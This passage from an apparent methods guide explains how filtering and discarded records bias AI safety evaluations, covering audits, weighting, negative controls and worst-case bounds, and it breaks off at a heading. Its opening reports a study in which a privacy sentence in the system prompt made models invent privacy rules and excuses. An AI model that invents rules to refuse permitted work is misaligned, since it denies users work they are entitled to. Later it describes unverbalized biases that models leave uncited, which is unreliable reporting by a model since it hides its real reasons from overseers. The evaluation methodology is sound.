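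Singh's main finding holds up better. Adding a sentence about privacy and data security to the system prompt raised the number of invented privacy rules and similar excuses from 1 in 396 kept runs to 15 in 380. The new prompt also changed how many runs were kept, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, which had 96 kept runs without the sentence and 75 with it. That difference gives a χ² of 9.0 and a p-value of about 0.003, though the test is approximate because the same requests appear under both prompts. It would pass Microsoft's threshold, which suits a company that runs many experiments, but a researcher defending a single comparison should probably investigate it. Lost runs can't explain the increase in the GPT models, which lost only three runs in total while their count of invented excuses rose from none in 237 runs to 10 in 240.

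### Reading an exclusion table

Many papers report their exclusions in a table that lists each filter and the number of records it removed. These numbers depend on the order of the filters, so they are a poor guide to how much each filter matters by itself. In their study of agent behaviour, Zhao and colleagues counted each discarded trajectory under the first test it failed. They tested for at least five events before testing for at least five steps that could be annotated. Every step contains at least one event, so any trajectory that failed the events test would also have failed the steps test. In the reverse order, the steps test would have removed at least 43,001 trajectories instead of 21,820, and the events test would have removed none.

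We can measure how strict a filter was by dividing the number of records it removed by the number that reached it. The test for events removed 8.2% of the 259,557 trajectories that reached it, and the test for steps removed 9.3% of 235,616. The table doesn't split these losses by model, so a reader can't tell whether the filters mainly removed records from a few terse models or removed similar shares from all of them.

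A separate list shows how many trajectories each source contributed before and after filtering. GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, supplied the most, 65,915, but only 90 of them remain. The cap of 30 trajectories per combination of model and harness (the software that runs the agent) explains the drop, because the remaining GAIA runs come from three models and one harness. Two smaller sources, AgentOccam and WebVoyager, lost all their trajectories.

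The table may also omit filtering done before its first row or after its last. For a benchmark of very long tasks, Zhao and colleagues counted 503 complete trajectories as their raw data, but they had already excluded 698 runs because the log kept only the last phase of each. The table therefore leaves out more than half of that benchmark's runs, and these may well have been the longest, since they had continued through several phases. After the last row, the researchers filtered again for their analysis of language, keeping only trajectories with at least 50 words of prose. This filter is more likely to remove trajectories from agents that write very little.

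#### The same filter, applied to different models

A table with a column for each model is much more informative. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for "unverbalized" biases, which are features of an application that change a model's decision although the model doesn't cite them as a reason. The discarded items here are candidate biases, such as a preference for formal writing, but the table can be read in the same way. For loan applications, another language model proposed 256 candidates. The researchers removed 65 duplicates and 39 that they couldn't test cleanly, and these losses were the same for every model. The remaining 152 then went through filters that depended on each model's behaviour:

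| Loan applications | QwQ-32B | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested | 152 | 152 |
| Dropped because the model often cites them anyway | 53 | 86 |
| Dropped because the model cites them when they change its decision | 71 | 45 |
| No significant effect | 25 | 20 |
| Reported as unverbalized biases | 3 | 1 |

The opening filter removed 35% of the candidates for QwQ-32B and 57% for Grok. For university admissions, it removed 87% of Grok's candidates, and the search then found no unverbalized biases. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that Grok's underlying biases still exist. The filter deliberately removes biases that a model openly cites, because the study counts only unverbalized ones, so the last row is not a count of all the biases each model has.

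The filter's errors are harder to excuse because they also affect some models more than others. Grok often mentions an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the detector sometimes counts this as citing the background as a reason. Any real bias dropped this way is missing from Grok's total. However, the recorded reasons suggest that the filter explains only part of Grok's low count. Across the study's three tasks, the search reported 30 biases for at least one other model, and Grok shared three of them. Of the other 27, 10 were recorded as excluded because Grok mentioned the feature and 17 because there was no significant effect.

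### Signs inside the kept records

An evaluator who has only the archive can still look for signs of selection, such as gaps in the run numbers. If the software numbers runs in the order they start, and the archive holds 640 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, 360 are missing. A continuous block of missing numbers suggests an outage, while gaps scattered through the whole period are more consistent with a filter that responded to individual runs. Neither pattern is conclusive, since some databases skip numbers when a write fails and several projects may share one counter. This check can't detect runs lost after the last surviving number, and it doesn't work if identifiers are random.

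A retention rule with a threshold can leave a sharp edge in the data. If many replies have a classifier score just above 0.5 and none has a score just below it, someone probably discarded everything under 0.5. The trajectories that Zhao and colleagues kept would show such an edge at five steps even if they had never published their filters. An edge shows where the cut was but not how much data was discarded. An imperfect filter, such as the classifier in the example of Models X and Y, may leave no visible edge.

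A lack of failures is another warning sign of selection. Even if an attack works 90% of the time, the chance that 100 independent attempts all succeed is about 1 in 38,000. A log containing only 100 successes is therefore much more likely to be a selection than a complete record. An archive from a long evaluation is suspect for the same reason if it contains no timeouts, crashes or unreadable grades.

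#### Associations that should not exist

A more systematic approach is to look for a relation that couldn't exist in the full data. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines a negative control outcome as one that the treatment can't plausibly affect or is known not to affect, so any association between the two must come from bias.

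The earlier example of two system prompts, with 140 replies in the old archive and 320 in the new one, shows how selection can be detected. Suppose 30% of the attacks concern poisons or explosives (300 of 1,000), as do 30% of the replies in the old archive (42 of 140). The 180 extra replies in the new archive are all refusals that name these substances, so the share there is 69% (222 of 320). A system prompt can't change which attacks the testers sent, so the difference between 30% and 69% must come from what happened afterwards. An evaluator could find this difference without seeing any of the discarded replies.

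*Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* (Gkatzionis, Davey Smith and Tilling, 2026) applies the method to UK Biobank, a large health database of volunteers. Mendelian randomization uses genetic differences between people to estimate the effect of something like drinking on health. The paper uses it to estimate the effect of various traits on a person's sex, which should be zero. The estimate for alcohol consumption differed from zero, with a p-value of 0.001. The effect nearly vanished with data weighted to resemble the population of England, which suggests that it came from who had volunteered.

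They then looked for real outcomes on which the weighted and unweighted data gave clearly different answers, and found four. All four concerned the effects of education, which was also associated with both sex and natural hair colour, so the controls would have correctly signalled bias. The controls were less reliable elsewhere. For example, height was not associated with sex, although the estimate of its effect on physical activity was plausibly biased. Alcohol was associated with sex but not with hair colour.

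A good control for this purpose doesn't have to influence who enters the sample. Gkatzionis and colleagues examined 16 ways selection could operate and seven types of control. The three types related to the hidden common causes of exposure and outcome gave the right answer in all 16 cases, while the other four each failed at least once. Their analysis is specific to studies that use genetic variants or similar instruments, but the principle probably applies here too. If skilled attackers tend to use one model and also tend to succeed, a control related to skill will be more useful than the day of the week.

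Negative controls also can't detect every kind of selection bias. If a filter changes the mix of records and the effect differs between kinds of record, the overall effect estimated from the archive can be wrong even when the archive contains no impossible association. The screen for file names may be an example. If models recognise benchmark tasks mainly from long issues, a sample of short ones will understate the effect.

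Even when an impossible association appears, selection may not be the cause. Researchers once took differences in gene frequencies between men and women in UK Biobank as evidence that recruitment had worked differently for the two sexes. According to *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits*, later work traced many of these associations mainly to a measurement error, in which probes meant for other chromosomes also picked up material from the sex chromosomes. In the example of the two prompts, a tool that labelled topics by reading the chatbot's reply could produce a similar false association. Finding no impossible association can also mislead, because two biases in opposite directions can cancel, as *Negative controls* warns. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state the suspected source and direction of the bias before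 they run the check, which makes an awkward result harder to explain away.

### Why a clean archive proves little

Suppose Models A and B each attempt 1,000 tasks, and this time each loses 200 records at the same stage, because the grader's verdict was unreadable. The discarded records match the kept ones in topic and length. The identifiers, score distributions and negative controls show nothing odd. Among the 800 kept records, 80 of Model A's replies are harmful and 120 of Model B's are, so Model A looks safer. Here are two populations that would both produce this archive:

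| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful among the 800 kept | 80 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| Population 1: harmful among the 200 discarded | 20 | 30 |
| Population 1: true harm rate | 10% | 15% |
| Population 2: harmful among the 200 discarded | 160 | 10 |
| Population 2: true harm rate | 24% | 13% |

In the first population, selection is harmless and both rates are correct. In the second, the grader failed mostly on Model A's harmful replies, and Model B is actually safer. The archive, the counts and the features of the discarded records are identical in the two populations, so any test that uses only these will give the same result for both. The evaluator might find the second population far-fetched, and could be right, but would be relying on knowledge of the grader, not on the archive.

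*Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* makes the same point about surveys and describes a rare exception. Geneticists can learn something about who took part in a study from the participants' DNA alone, because they can use the laws of inheritance to predict what relatives' DNA should look like without selection. There is no comparable law for how often a chatbot should give harmful replies. To tell the two populations apart, someone has to find out what was in at least some of the discarded records, for example by drawing a few at random and grading them by hand.

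## Random audits and weighting

Suppose the evaluator of Model X still has the 7,400 replies that the classifier discarded. The archive of flagged replies held 800 harmful ones and showed a harm rate of 30.8%. Labelling every discard would cost too much, so the evaluator draws 370 of them at random, and reviewers find 10 harmful replies. Each discard had one chance in twenty of entering the sample, so each sampled reply stands for twenty discards. The estimated number of harmful replies is

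800 + 20 × 10 = 1,000

or 10% of the 10,000 attacks, which is the true rate.

The count of 10 was partly luck, and another draw could easily have found 7 or 14. The standard error is about 61 replies, which gives a 95% interval from about 8.8% to 11.2%. The same kind of audit works for Model Y. A random 365 of its 9,125 discards would contain about 4 harmful replies, each with a weight of 25, so the estimate would be 400 + 25 × 4 = 500, or 5%. Together, the two audits need 735 extra labels to put the models in the right order, which a million more flagged replies could not do.

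The evaluator still has to use the weights. Reviewers have now labelled 2,970 of Model X's replies and found 810 harmful. The unweighted rate is 27.3%, which is nearly as wrong as the rate from the original archive.

### Why the weights work

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed the general form of this calculation. Let Yᵢ be 1 if record i is harmful and 0 if not, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. Let δᵢ be 1 if the record ends up in the sample and 0 if it doesn't. Then

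estimated total = sum over all records of δᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ

Only δᵢ depends on the draw. Over repeated draws it averages πᵢ, so each term averages πᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ = Yᵢ, and the sum averages the true total. This method is called *inverse-probability weighting* because it weights each kept record by one divided by its inclusion probability. The flagged replies were certain to be labelled, so their weight is 1, and the sampled discards have a weight of 20. This result holds regardless of how the classifier works or why some replies are harmful.

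It does require a known, non-zero inclusion probability for every record. In the original archive, the 7,400 discards had a probability of zero. Their terms vanish whatever Yᵢ is, and no reweighting of the flagged replies can bring the missing 200 harmful ones back. If a reviewer instead browses the discards and picks out a few interesting ones, the probabilities may be above zero, but nobody knows what to divide by. (Analysts sometimes estimate such probabilities with a model, which adds assumptions that a random draw avoids.)

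*Unequal probability sampling*, a set of course notes, proves that the inclusion probabilities of all records add up to the expected sample size. For Model X, they add up to 2,600 × 1 + 7,400 × 0.05 = 2,970, which matches the number of replies that reviewers labelled. If the sum in a real log is far from the number of labelled records, someone has probably stored the wrong probabilities.

The chance of an audit may depend on anything the evaluator can see, including how suspicious a reply looks, as long as the evaluator records that chance. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this for companies choosing between versions of a customer-service system. A language model cheaply scores every transcript, and people review some of them, mainly where the model's scores are least reliable. Averaging only the human verdicts can give a biased answer,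 however many transcripts people review, because the reviewed transcripts are deliberately unrepresentative.

Their estimator starts from the average machine score and adds a correction. Each reviewed transcript contributes the human verdict minus the machine score, divided by its chance of review. For Model X, the classifier counts 2,600 harmful replies. Reviewers of the archive remove 1,800 false alarms, and the audit adds 20 × 10 = 200 misses, which gives 1,000 again. When Ao and colleagues tested the method on support tickets, it picked the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by about 90%.

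*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar plan for researchers who use a language model to code documents. A person reads every record that the model flags or finds ambiguous, every record where a structured field contradicts the model, and a random sample of the rest. The paper also warns about small counts. In one of its tests, a pilot of 400 records contained only four misses, too few for its diagnostic to give a conclusive result. Model Y's audit also found only four misses, so its 5% figure is less precise than it looks, with an exact interval of about 4.3% to 6.5%.

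### The price of small probabilities

With only 370 reviews to spend, an evaluator will be tempted to spend most of them on the discards that look worst. Suppose a risk score picks out the 1,000 most suspicious of Model X's discards. Whether this helps depends on how many of the 200 harmful discards are really among them. The table gives the 95% margin of error on the harm rate, in percentage points:

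| How the evaluator spends 370 reviews | Good score (180 of the 200 are among the 1,000) | Poor score (100 of the 200 are) |
|---|---|---|
| All 7,400 discards have the same chance | ±1.2 | ±1.2 |
| 300 on the suspicious discards, 70 on the rest | ±0.9 | ±1.9 |
| 365 on the suspicious discards, 5 on the rest | ±3.1 | ±7.0 |

The estimate is right on average in every cell, even with the poor score. But the last plan is much less precise than simple random sampling, because each of the 6,400 harmless-looking replies has only a 1 in 1,280 chance of being sampled. If records enter the sample independently, a harmful record with inclusion probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated total, which is 19 when π is 1/20 and 1,279 when π is 1/1,280.

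The evaluator may not notice the problem. With the good score, those five reviews would include no harmful replies in about 98 audits out of 100. The estimate would then be slightly low on average, and the usual formula would give a narrow interval because five harmless replies have no variation. In the other two audits, one harmful reply would count as 1,280 and add 12.8 percentage points to the estimated harm rate.

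#### Pinterest's daily sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to posts violating a policy. User reports are a poor substitute because many people don't report the violating content they see, and some went looking for it. In Pinterest's data, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

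Existing safety models give each post a risk score, which affects only the post's chance of entering the sample:

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

p = weight / sum of all weights

Here p is the chance that any one draw picks the post, and ε is a small positive number that keeps this chance above zero. A post too new to have a score gets a typical one, so that it can enter the sample too. A language model then labels the sampled posts under a written policy, and the system computes

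prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) / sum of (views / p)

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If two posts have the same number of views but risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the system is about nine times as likely to draw the first, which then counts about one ninth as much. A high score therefore makes a post more likely to get a label but doesn't push the estimate up. Across three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

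To monitor the cost of uneven weights, Pinterest reports an effective sample size. If aᵢ is the weight of the i-th sampled post in the estimate, which here is its views divided by p, then

effective sample size = (sum of aᵢ)² / sum of aᵢ²

Ten posts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is 100² / 8,290, or about 1.2.

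Dobi and colleagues used a simulation with 10,000 sampled posts to test how strongly the scores should influence the draw. Using the score as above narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual size and the interval became 2.9 times as wide. When they made the risk scores much less accurate in another test, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 63%.

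The effective sample size barely changed in that second test, because the loss of precision came from finding fewer violations. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report a more serious case of a misleading effective sample size. They tried to predict the quality of several chatbot configurations by reweighting logged replies from another one. Even after they stabilised the weights and raised the effective sample size above 80%, the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, which is close to chance, because the log contained too few replies of the kind that the other configurations would typically produce.

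Landesberg and Narayan generated new replies and scored them with a cheap judge, a method that ranked 94% of pairs correctly. They had calibrated the judge against a small set of labels from GPT-5, a more expensive model whose verdicts served as the reference in place of human ones. They also recommend collecting a few such labels for each configuration to test whether the calibration still holds. The calibration failed this test for one configuration they had deliberately made unhelpful, which allowed them to withhold its score.

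### When harm is rare, false positives dominate

Weighting corrects for which records people label, but the labels themselves may be wrong. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the labeller catches, and f the share of clean records that it wrongly calls violations. Then

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose 1,000 of every million views go to violating posts. A labeller with r = 90% and f = 0.1% catches 900 of them but also flags 999 of the 999,000 clean views. The measured prevalence is 1,899 per million, which is 90% too high. With the same f, a labeller that caught every violation would give an even higher estimate of 1,999 per million. False positives dominate because there are 999 clean views for every violating one. If violations made up 10% of views, the first labeller's estimate would be about 9% too low.

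Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, the correction gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, which is the true prevalence. But the result depends heavily on f. If the team thought f was 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.04%, less than half the true value. Measuring f that precisely requires checking many posts, since a thousand clean posts would contain only about one false positive.

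Pinterest therefore usually publishes the uncorrected figure and tries to keep f low. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. People estimate r and f by checking a random part of the daily sample and applying the same weights. A set of test posts chosen for convenience could give the wrong error rates if the labeller makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts than on others.

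In an audit of discards, the weights multiply such mistakes. If Model X's reviewers wrongly called 1% of harmless replies harmful, they would add 3.6 false cases to the sample of 370, and each would count twenty times, raising the estimated harm rate by 0.7 points. It makes sense to have a second person check every discarded reply marked harmful, since there are few of them and each has a large effect on the estimate.

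### An audit of 20,000 mental-health chats

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, combined a filtered review with a random one. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. When a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury, the chatbot can mention a crisis line, and a separate classifier can display a banner offering help. A failure is a conversation with such signs in which neither happened.

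The team drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model judged each one four times, and clinicians reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed:

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
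| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed signs of risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The flagging rule required one flag out of four in September, but this produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so the December rule required three. The change probably doesn't explain why only September has failures, because the judge had flagged all three of the failed conversations at least three times. Three failures against zero is still too small a difference to show that Ash improved.

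The same three failures give very different rates:

| Calculation | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 800 | Known failures among flagged conversations | 0.38% |
| 3 of 80 | How often the chatbot also failed when the classifier had missed a confirmed risk | 3.75% |
| 3 of 20,000 | Known failures among all sampled conversations | 0.015% |

Stamatis and colleagues report the first as their main rate for the filtered review. Its denominator includes 264 conversations in which clinicians found no sign of risk, so a judge that raised more false alarms would lower the rate without making anyone safer. The second measures one layer of protection under difficult conditions and is weak evidence about the whole system. The third counts all conversations without clinician review as successes.

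The filtered review can't be used to calculate how often Ash fails when a user is at risk, which is probably what a reader most wants to know. That calculation requires the total number of at-risk conversations, and clinicians didn't check the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught.

#### The random sample

The team also drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who didn't know what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six conversations showed signs of risk. The judge had flagged all six at the December threshold, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

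If none of 600 random conversations is a failure, we can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 0.5% of conversations. That still allows up to 100 failures in 20,000, compared with the three the team found. The bound is also less reassuring than it may sound, because only six of the 600 conversations gave Ash a chance to fail.

The evidence about at-risk users comes from the other six. If Ash failed in a quarter of at-risk conversations, there would still be about an 18% chance of all six going well. From these six, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 39%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 at-risk conversations without a failure. If at-risk conversations occur at a rate of one in a hundred chats, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random chats to find that many. Weighted sampling could reduce that work by giving flagged conversations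 a high chance of review and the rest a low but known one.

The six cases also leave doubt about the judge. Catching six out of six is compatible with catching only 54% of at-risk conversations. Stamatis and colleagues allow for this by dividing the three known failures by 0.54, which gives about 5.5 failures in 20,000. The adjustment assumes that Ash fails equally often in the conversations that the judge catches and in those it misses. If a user's hints are too indirect for the judge, they may also be too indirect for Ash, in which case 5.5 would be too low. (Ash did recognise one user's private code of symbols and colours for self-harm after the classifier had missed it, so the two don't always fail together.)

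Six at-risk conversations in the random sample of 600 suggest about 200 in the full set, with an interval from about 70 to 430. If all the classifier's detections were genuine, the full set would contain at least 456 + 80 = 536, which is above that interval. Some of the detections were therefore probably false alarms, unless the classifier and the clinicians used different definitions of risk.

All 20,000 conversations came from users who had agreed to share data for research. These users may differ from others in how distressed or trusting they are, and sampling at random among them cannot correct for any such difference.

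### When the gate prevents the outcome

Model X's discarded replies existed, so someone could go back and label them, but some filters prevent the outcome from happening. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Similarly, when a safety filter blocks a prompt before the model can reply, there is no reply to label.

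D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem while consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to know whether an algorithm could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the algorithm would have refused someone the officers had approved, but there were no records for people the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved, because they never received loans.

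Suppose an algorithm would approve 650 loan applicants, of whom loan officers approved 500 and refused 150. If 40 of the 500 defaulted, the algorithm's default rate could be anywhere from 6% (40/650), if none of the 150 would have defaulted, to 29% (190/650), if all of them would have. More data from the same officers would not narrow this range if they kept refusing the same share of the applicants the algorithm would approve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants alone misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms for the full set of applicants.

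Comparing similar applicants isn't enough to narrow the range to a single answer, because officers may act on impressions that nobody recorded. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers. It gets exact answers if the recorded details account for the decisions and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Horvitz–Thompson weighting needs much the same condition.

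A randomised trial can measure the difference in mistakes between two groups of decision-makers, even when neither group's total is known. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing loan officers who receive an algorithm's advice with officers who don't. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of applicants who would repay, apart from chance. If one group approves ten more of these applicants, it must also wrongly refuse ten fewer. This works only if repayment depends on whether the applicant gets a loan and not on how the officer reached the decision.

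To find out how refused applicants would have behaved, the lender would have to approve a random few of them and accept some losses. AI companies can study blocked prompts more cheaply by running a random sample of them through the model, showing the replies only to reviewers, and weighting the results as in Model X's audit.

#### Launch logs behind a gate

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies a case where the company itself chooses which product changes get an A/B test. A team at a company such as Spotify, where Schultzberg works, changes a prompt or swaps a model and wants to know whether users will benefit. An A/B test would show this but takes time, so the team would like to run a quick offline evaluation first, launch the change if the result is very good, drop it if very bad, and A/B test only the cases in between.

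This is safe only if past changes that did well in the evaluation also did well with users. R² is one summary of that relationship. It is the share of the variation in user effects that a straight-line fit to the evaluation effects can predict. Measurement noise in both effects makes the relationship look weaker than it is, so Schultzberg subtracts the known noise before calculating R².

The subtraction goes wrong if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an earlier check. In Schultzberg's example, both true effects have a variance of 1, the noise adds 0.5 to each, and the true R² is 0.6. In a complete log the evaluation results would have a variance of 1.5, and subtracting 0.5 would correctly leave 1. But the earlier check admitted only changes with above-average results, which cuts the variance to about 0.545, and subtracting 0.5 leaves just 0.045. The same check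 reduces the covariance between the two effects to 0.281 and the corrected variance of the user effects to 0.745, so

R² = 0.281² / (0.045 × 0.745) ≈ 2.4

R² cannot exceed 1, so the standard repair replaces the impossible figures with the nearest possible ones, which gives an R² of exactly 1. The evaluation then looks like a perfect predictor, and the team may launch changes it should have tested. Without the noise correction, the same log would have given an R² of about 0.12. A team that knows the old rule can build it into the calculation, or use weights if the rule let changes through with known probabilities.

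#### Drift that nobody can see

Once the team launches high-scoring changes without an A/B test, it stops learning how those changes affect users. The new gate depends on a recorded score, rather than a private impression like a loan officer's, so the team can still fit a line to the changes it does test. But it can't check whether that line holds for the changes it launches untested.

Schultzberg simulated a gate that launches changes scoring above about +2.9 percentage points in an evaluation, designed so that at most 10% of launches bring users no benefit or make things worse. Partway through the simulation, large gains in the evaluation stop helping users, as could happen if developers learned to optimize for the evaluation. The share of bad launches rises to 31%, or about 6 of the 19 launches in each period. A monitor that uses only the changes still going through A/B tests detects the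 problem in 1.7% of runs.

If the team audits a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise launch untested, by running an A/B test on each, the monitor detects the break in 96% of simulated runs, typically after three or four periods. The number of bad launches after the break falls from 59 to 23 per run. The simulation covers only one kind of break. Auditing 40% is a lot, so a real team might choose a lower rate and accept slower detection. With no audits, it could not detect a break confined to the launches it doesn't test.

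### What to log from the start

Nearly all of these repairs need information that is easy to record when an evaluation starts and difficult or impossible to reconstruct later. The minimum is fairly small:

| What to log | When | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier for every attempt, with the model and prompt versions | Before the attempt starts | Correct denominators |
| The stage at which a record dropped out, the reason, and the version of the retention rule | When it drops out | Comparing losses between models |
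| The inclusion probability | When the system draws the sample | Weighting |
| The full text of a random holdout | Before the retention rule runs | Finding out what the rule discards |

Evaluators should store the probabilities, not just the method for calculating them, because a later version of the risk model will give the same record a different score. Dobi and colleagues save the sampled items with their weights and labels, along with the versions of the prompt, policy and labelling model. Anyone with access can then recompute a published figure or trace a sudden jump to the few posts that caused it.

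The holdout is a random share of records that the evaluator keeps regardless of the retention rule. The selection should not depend on the model's reply, so it is safest to make it before the model replies. If the software makes one random choice per attack and applies it to every model, the holdout will contain the same attacks for each model, which allows a direct comparison. Reviewers should not be able to tell holdout records from flagged ones, since they may read a reply less carefully if they know a classifier has already passed it.

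A large holdout of attacks that testers wrote themselves requires little more than storage, but a large holdout of real users' chats means keeping, and perhaps reading, private conversations that were never flagged. A smaller holdout exposes fewer people but gives each sampled chat a larger weight. Suppose a company has a million unflagged chats, 2,000 of which contain a harmful reply. A holdout of one chat in a thousand would contain about two of those, too few for a useful estimate. A holdout of one in a hundred would contain about 20 and give a margin of error of about 44%, but it would require keeping 10,000 private chats.

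The company can reduce this cost by sampling risky chats more heavily, or by having a language model label the holdout and people check only part of it. It can also delete the text once the labels are final, because the weighted estimate uses only the labels and inclusion probabilities. A company that deletes unflagged traffic after 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, would have to finish labelling within that time. After deletion, nobody could correct a label or use the same chats to answer a new question.

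Pinterest keeps its samples in restricted tables with time limits and gives its labellers posts without users' identities. Hiding identities is harder with chats, because the text itself may reveal who wrote it. Stamatis and colleagues do not release their transcripts, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check the clinicians' decisions. Asking users for consent is fairer to them but leaves out everyone who declines. If users can delete their chats, the company should at least count deletions from the holdout, because it is no longer a random sample if users remove their most embarrassing conversations.

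## What can be concluded when discarded records are gone

Suppose nobody kept a random holdout, the discarded text is gone, and the developer has retired the models, so nobody can repeat the test. The evaluator knows that testers sent Model X 10,000 attacks and that the archive holds 800 harmful replies and 1,800 harmless ones. The harm rate is then somewhere between 8%, if all 7,400 missing replies were harmless, and 82%, if they were all harmful.

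### Worst-case bounds

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general form of this calculation:

lowest rate = rate among kept records × share kept

highest rate = lowest rate + share discarded

These *bounds* are the lowest and highest values that the data allow, and they hold no matter how the filter works. The distance between them equals the share of records discarded, here 74 percentage points.

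Assumptions about the discards can bring the bounds closer together:

| Assumption | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% to 82% | 4% to 95.3% |
| Discards are no more harmful than kept replies | 8% to 30.8% | 4% to 45.7% |
| The classifier flagged at least half of the harmful replies | 8% to 16% | 4% to 8% |

The assumption in the second row holds whenever the classifier flags at least as large a share of harmful replies as of harmless ones, which is close to a minimum requirement for a classifier. The assumption in the last row is stronger. It implies that Model X gave at most 1,600 harmful replies and Model Y at most 800, which is just enough to show that Model X is at least as dangerous as Model Y. This assumption would need evidence, such as an old test of the classifier on labelled replies from both models.

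Without assumptions about the discarded records, nobody could have ranked the two models, whatever the archives contained. The archives kept 26% of one model's records and 8.75% of the other's, and when two such shares add up to less than 100%, the models' worst-case ranges always overlap.

The 800 harmful replies in the archive already put Model X's overall harm rate at 8% or more, which rules out the claim that it is 5%. But as Manski points out, no archive can refute an assumption that concerns only the missing records, such as the assumption that they are missing at random. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility describes the resulting trade-off: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski adds that richer data can ease this trade-off but not remove it.

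#### When the total is missing too

The formula requires the share of replies that were kept. If nobody counted the attacks, the 2,600 archived replies could be nearly all of the replies or a tiny fraction of them, and Model X's harm rate could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%. Assuming that the discarded replies were harmful no more often than the kept ones lowers the upper limit to 30.8% but leaves the lower limit near zero. The evaluator can still report that the model gave at least 800 harmful replies.

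Even a rough upper limit on the total number of attacks narrows the range of possible harm rates. If billing records show that testers sent at most 20,000 attacks, the harm rate is at least 800/20,000, or 4%. It is at most 91%, because at least 1,800 of the replies were harmless.

The same method works for a severity score from 0 to 10. Setting every missing score to 0 gives the lowest possible average, and setting them all to 10 gives the highest. Cost has no maximum, so the method can't give an upper limit for average cost, but it can still bound the median. If 300 of 1,000 runs are missing, the median cost of all 1,000 must lie between about the 29th and 71st percentiles of the 700 kept runs.

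### Trimming bounds for comparisons

Suppose testers randomly assign 2,000 attacks to two system prompts, 1,000 to each:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies kept | 600 | 800 |
| Harmful replies kept | 180 | 320 |
| Harm rate among kept replies | 30% | 40% |

The archives suggest that the new prompt raised harm by 10 points, but the worst-case bounds for all the attacks, including those discarded, range from a 26-point fall to a 34-point rise.

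Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, gets a narrower range by assuming that the exposure can change retention in only one direction. Here, that means that if the filter keeps the reply to an attack under the old prompt, it would also keep the reply to that attack under the new one. All 600 replies kept under the old prompt then belong to the always-kept group from the earlier comparison of prompts. So do 600 of the 800 kept under the new prompt, apart from chance variation. The other 200 are kept only under the new prompt, but nobody can tell which ones they are.

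If all 200 extra replies were harmful, removing them leaves 120 harmful replies out of 600, or 20%. If none were harmful, removing them leaves 320 out of 600, or 53.3%. The rate under the old prompt is 30% and needs no trimming. For attacks whose replies the filter would keep under either prompt, the new prompt therefore changed the harmful rate by between −10 and +23.3 points. The archives don't show whether it lowered or raised that rate.

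In the earlier example where a new prompt made refusals trip the filter, the archives held 50 harmful replies out of 140 under the old prompt and 50 out of 320 under the new one, a fall of 20 percentage points. The same method gives a range from −35.7 points to zero for the effect. The true effect was zero, the upper end of that range.

#### What Lee found

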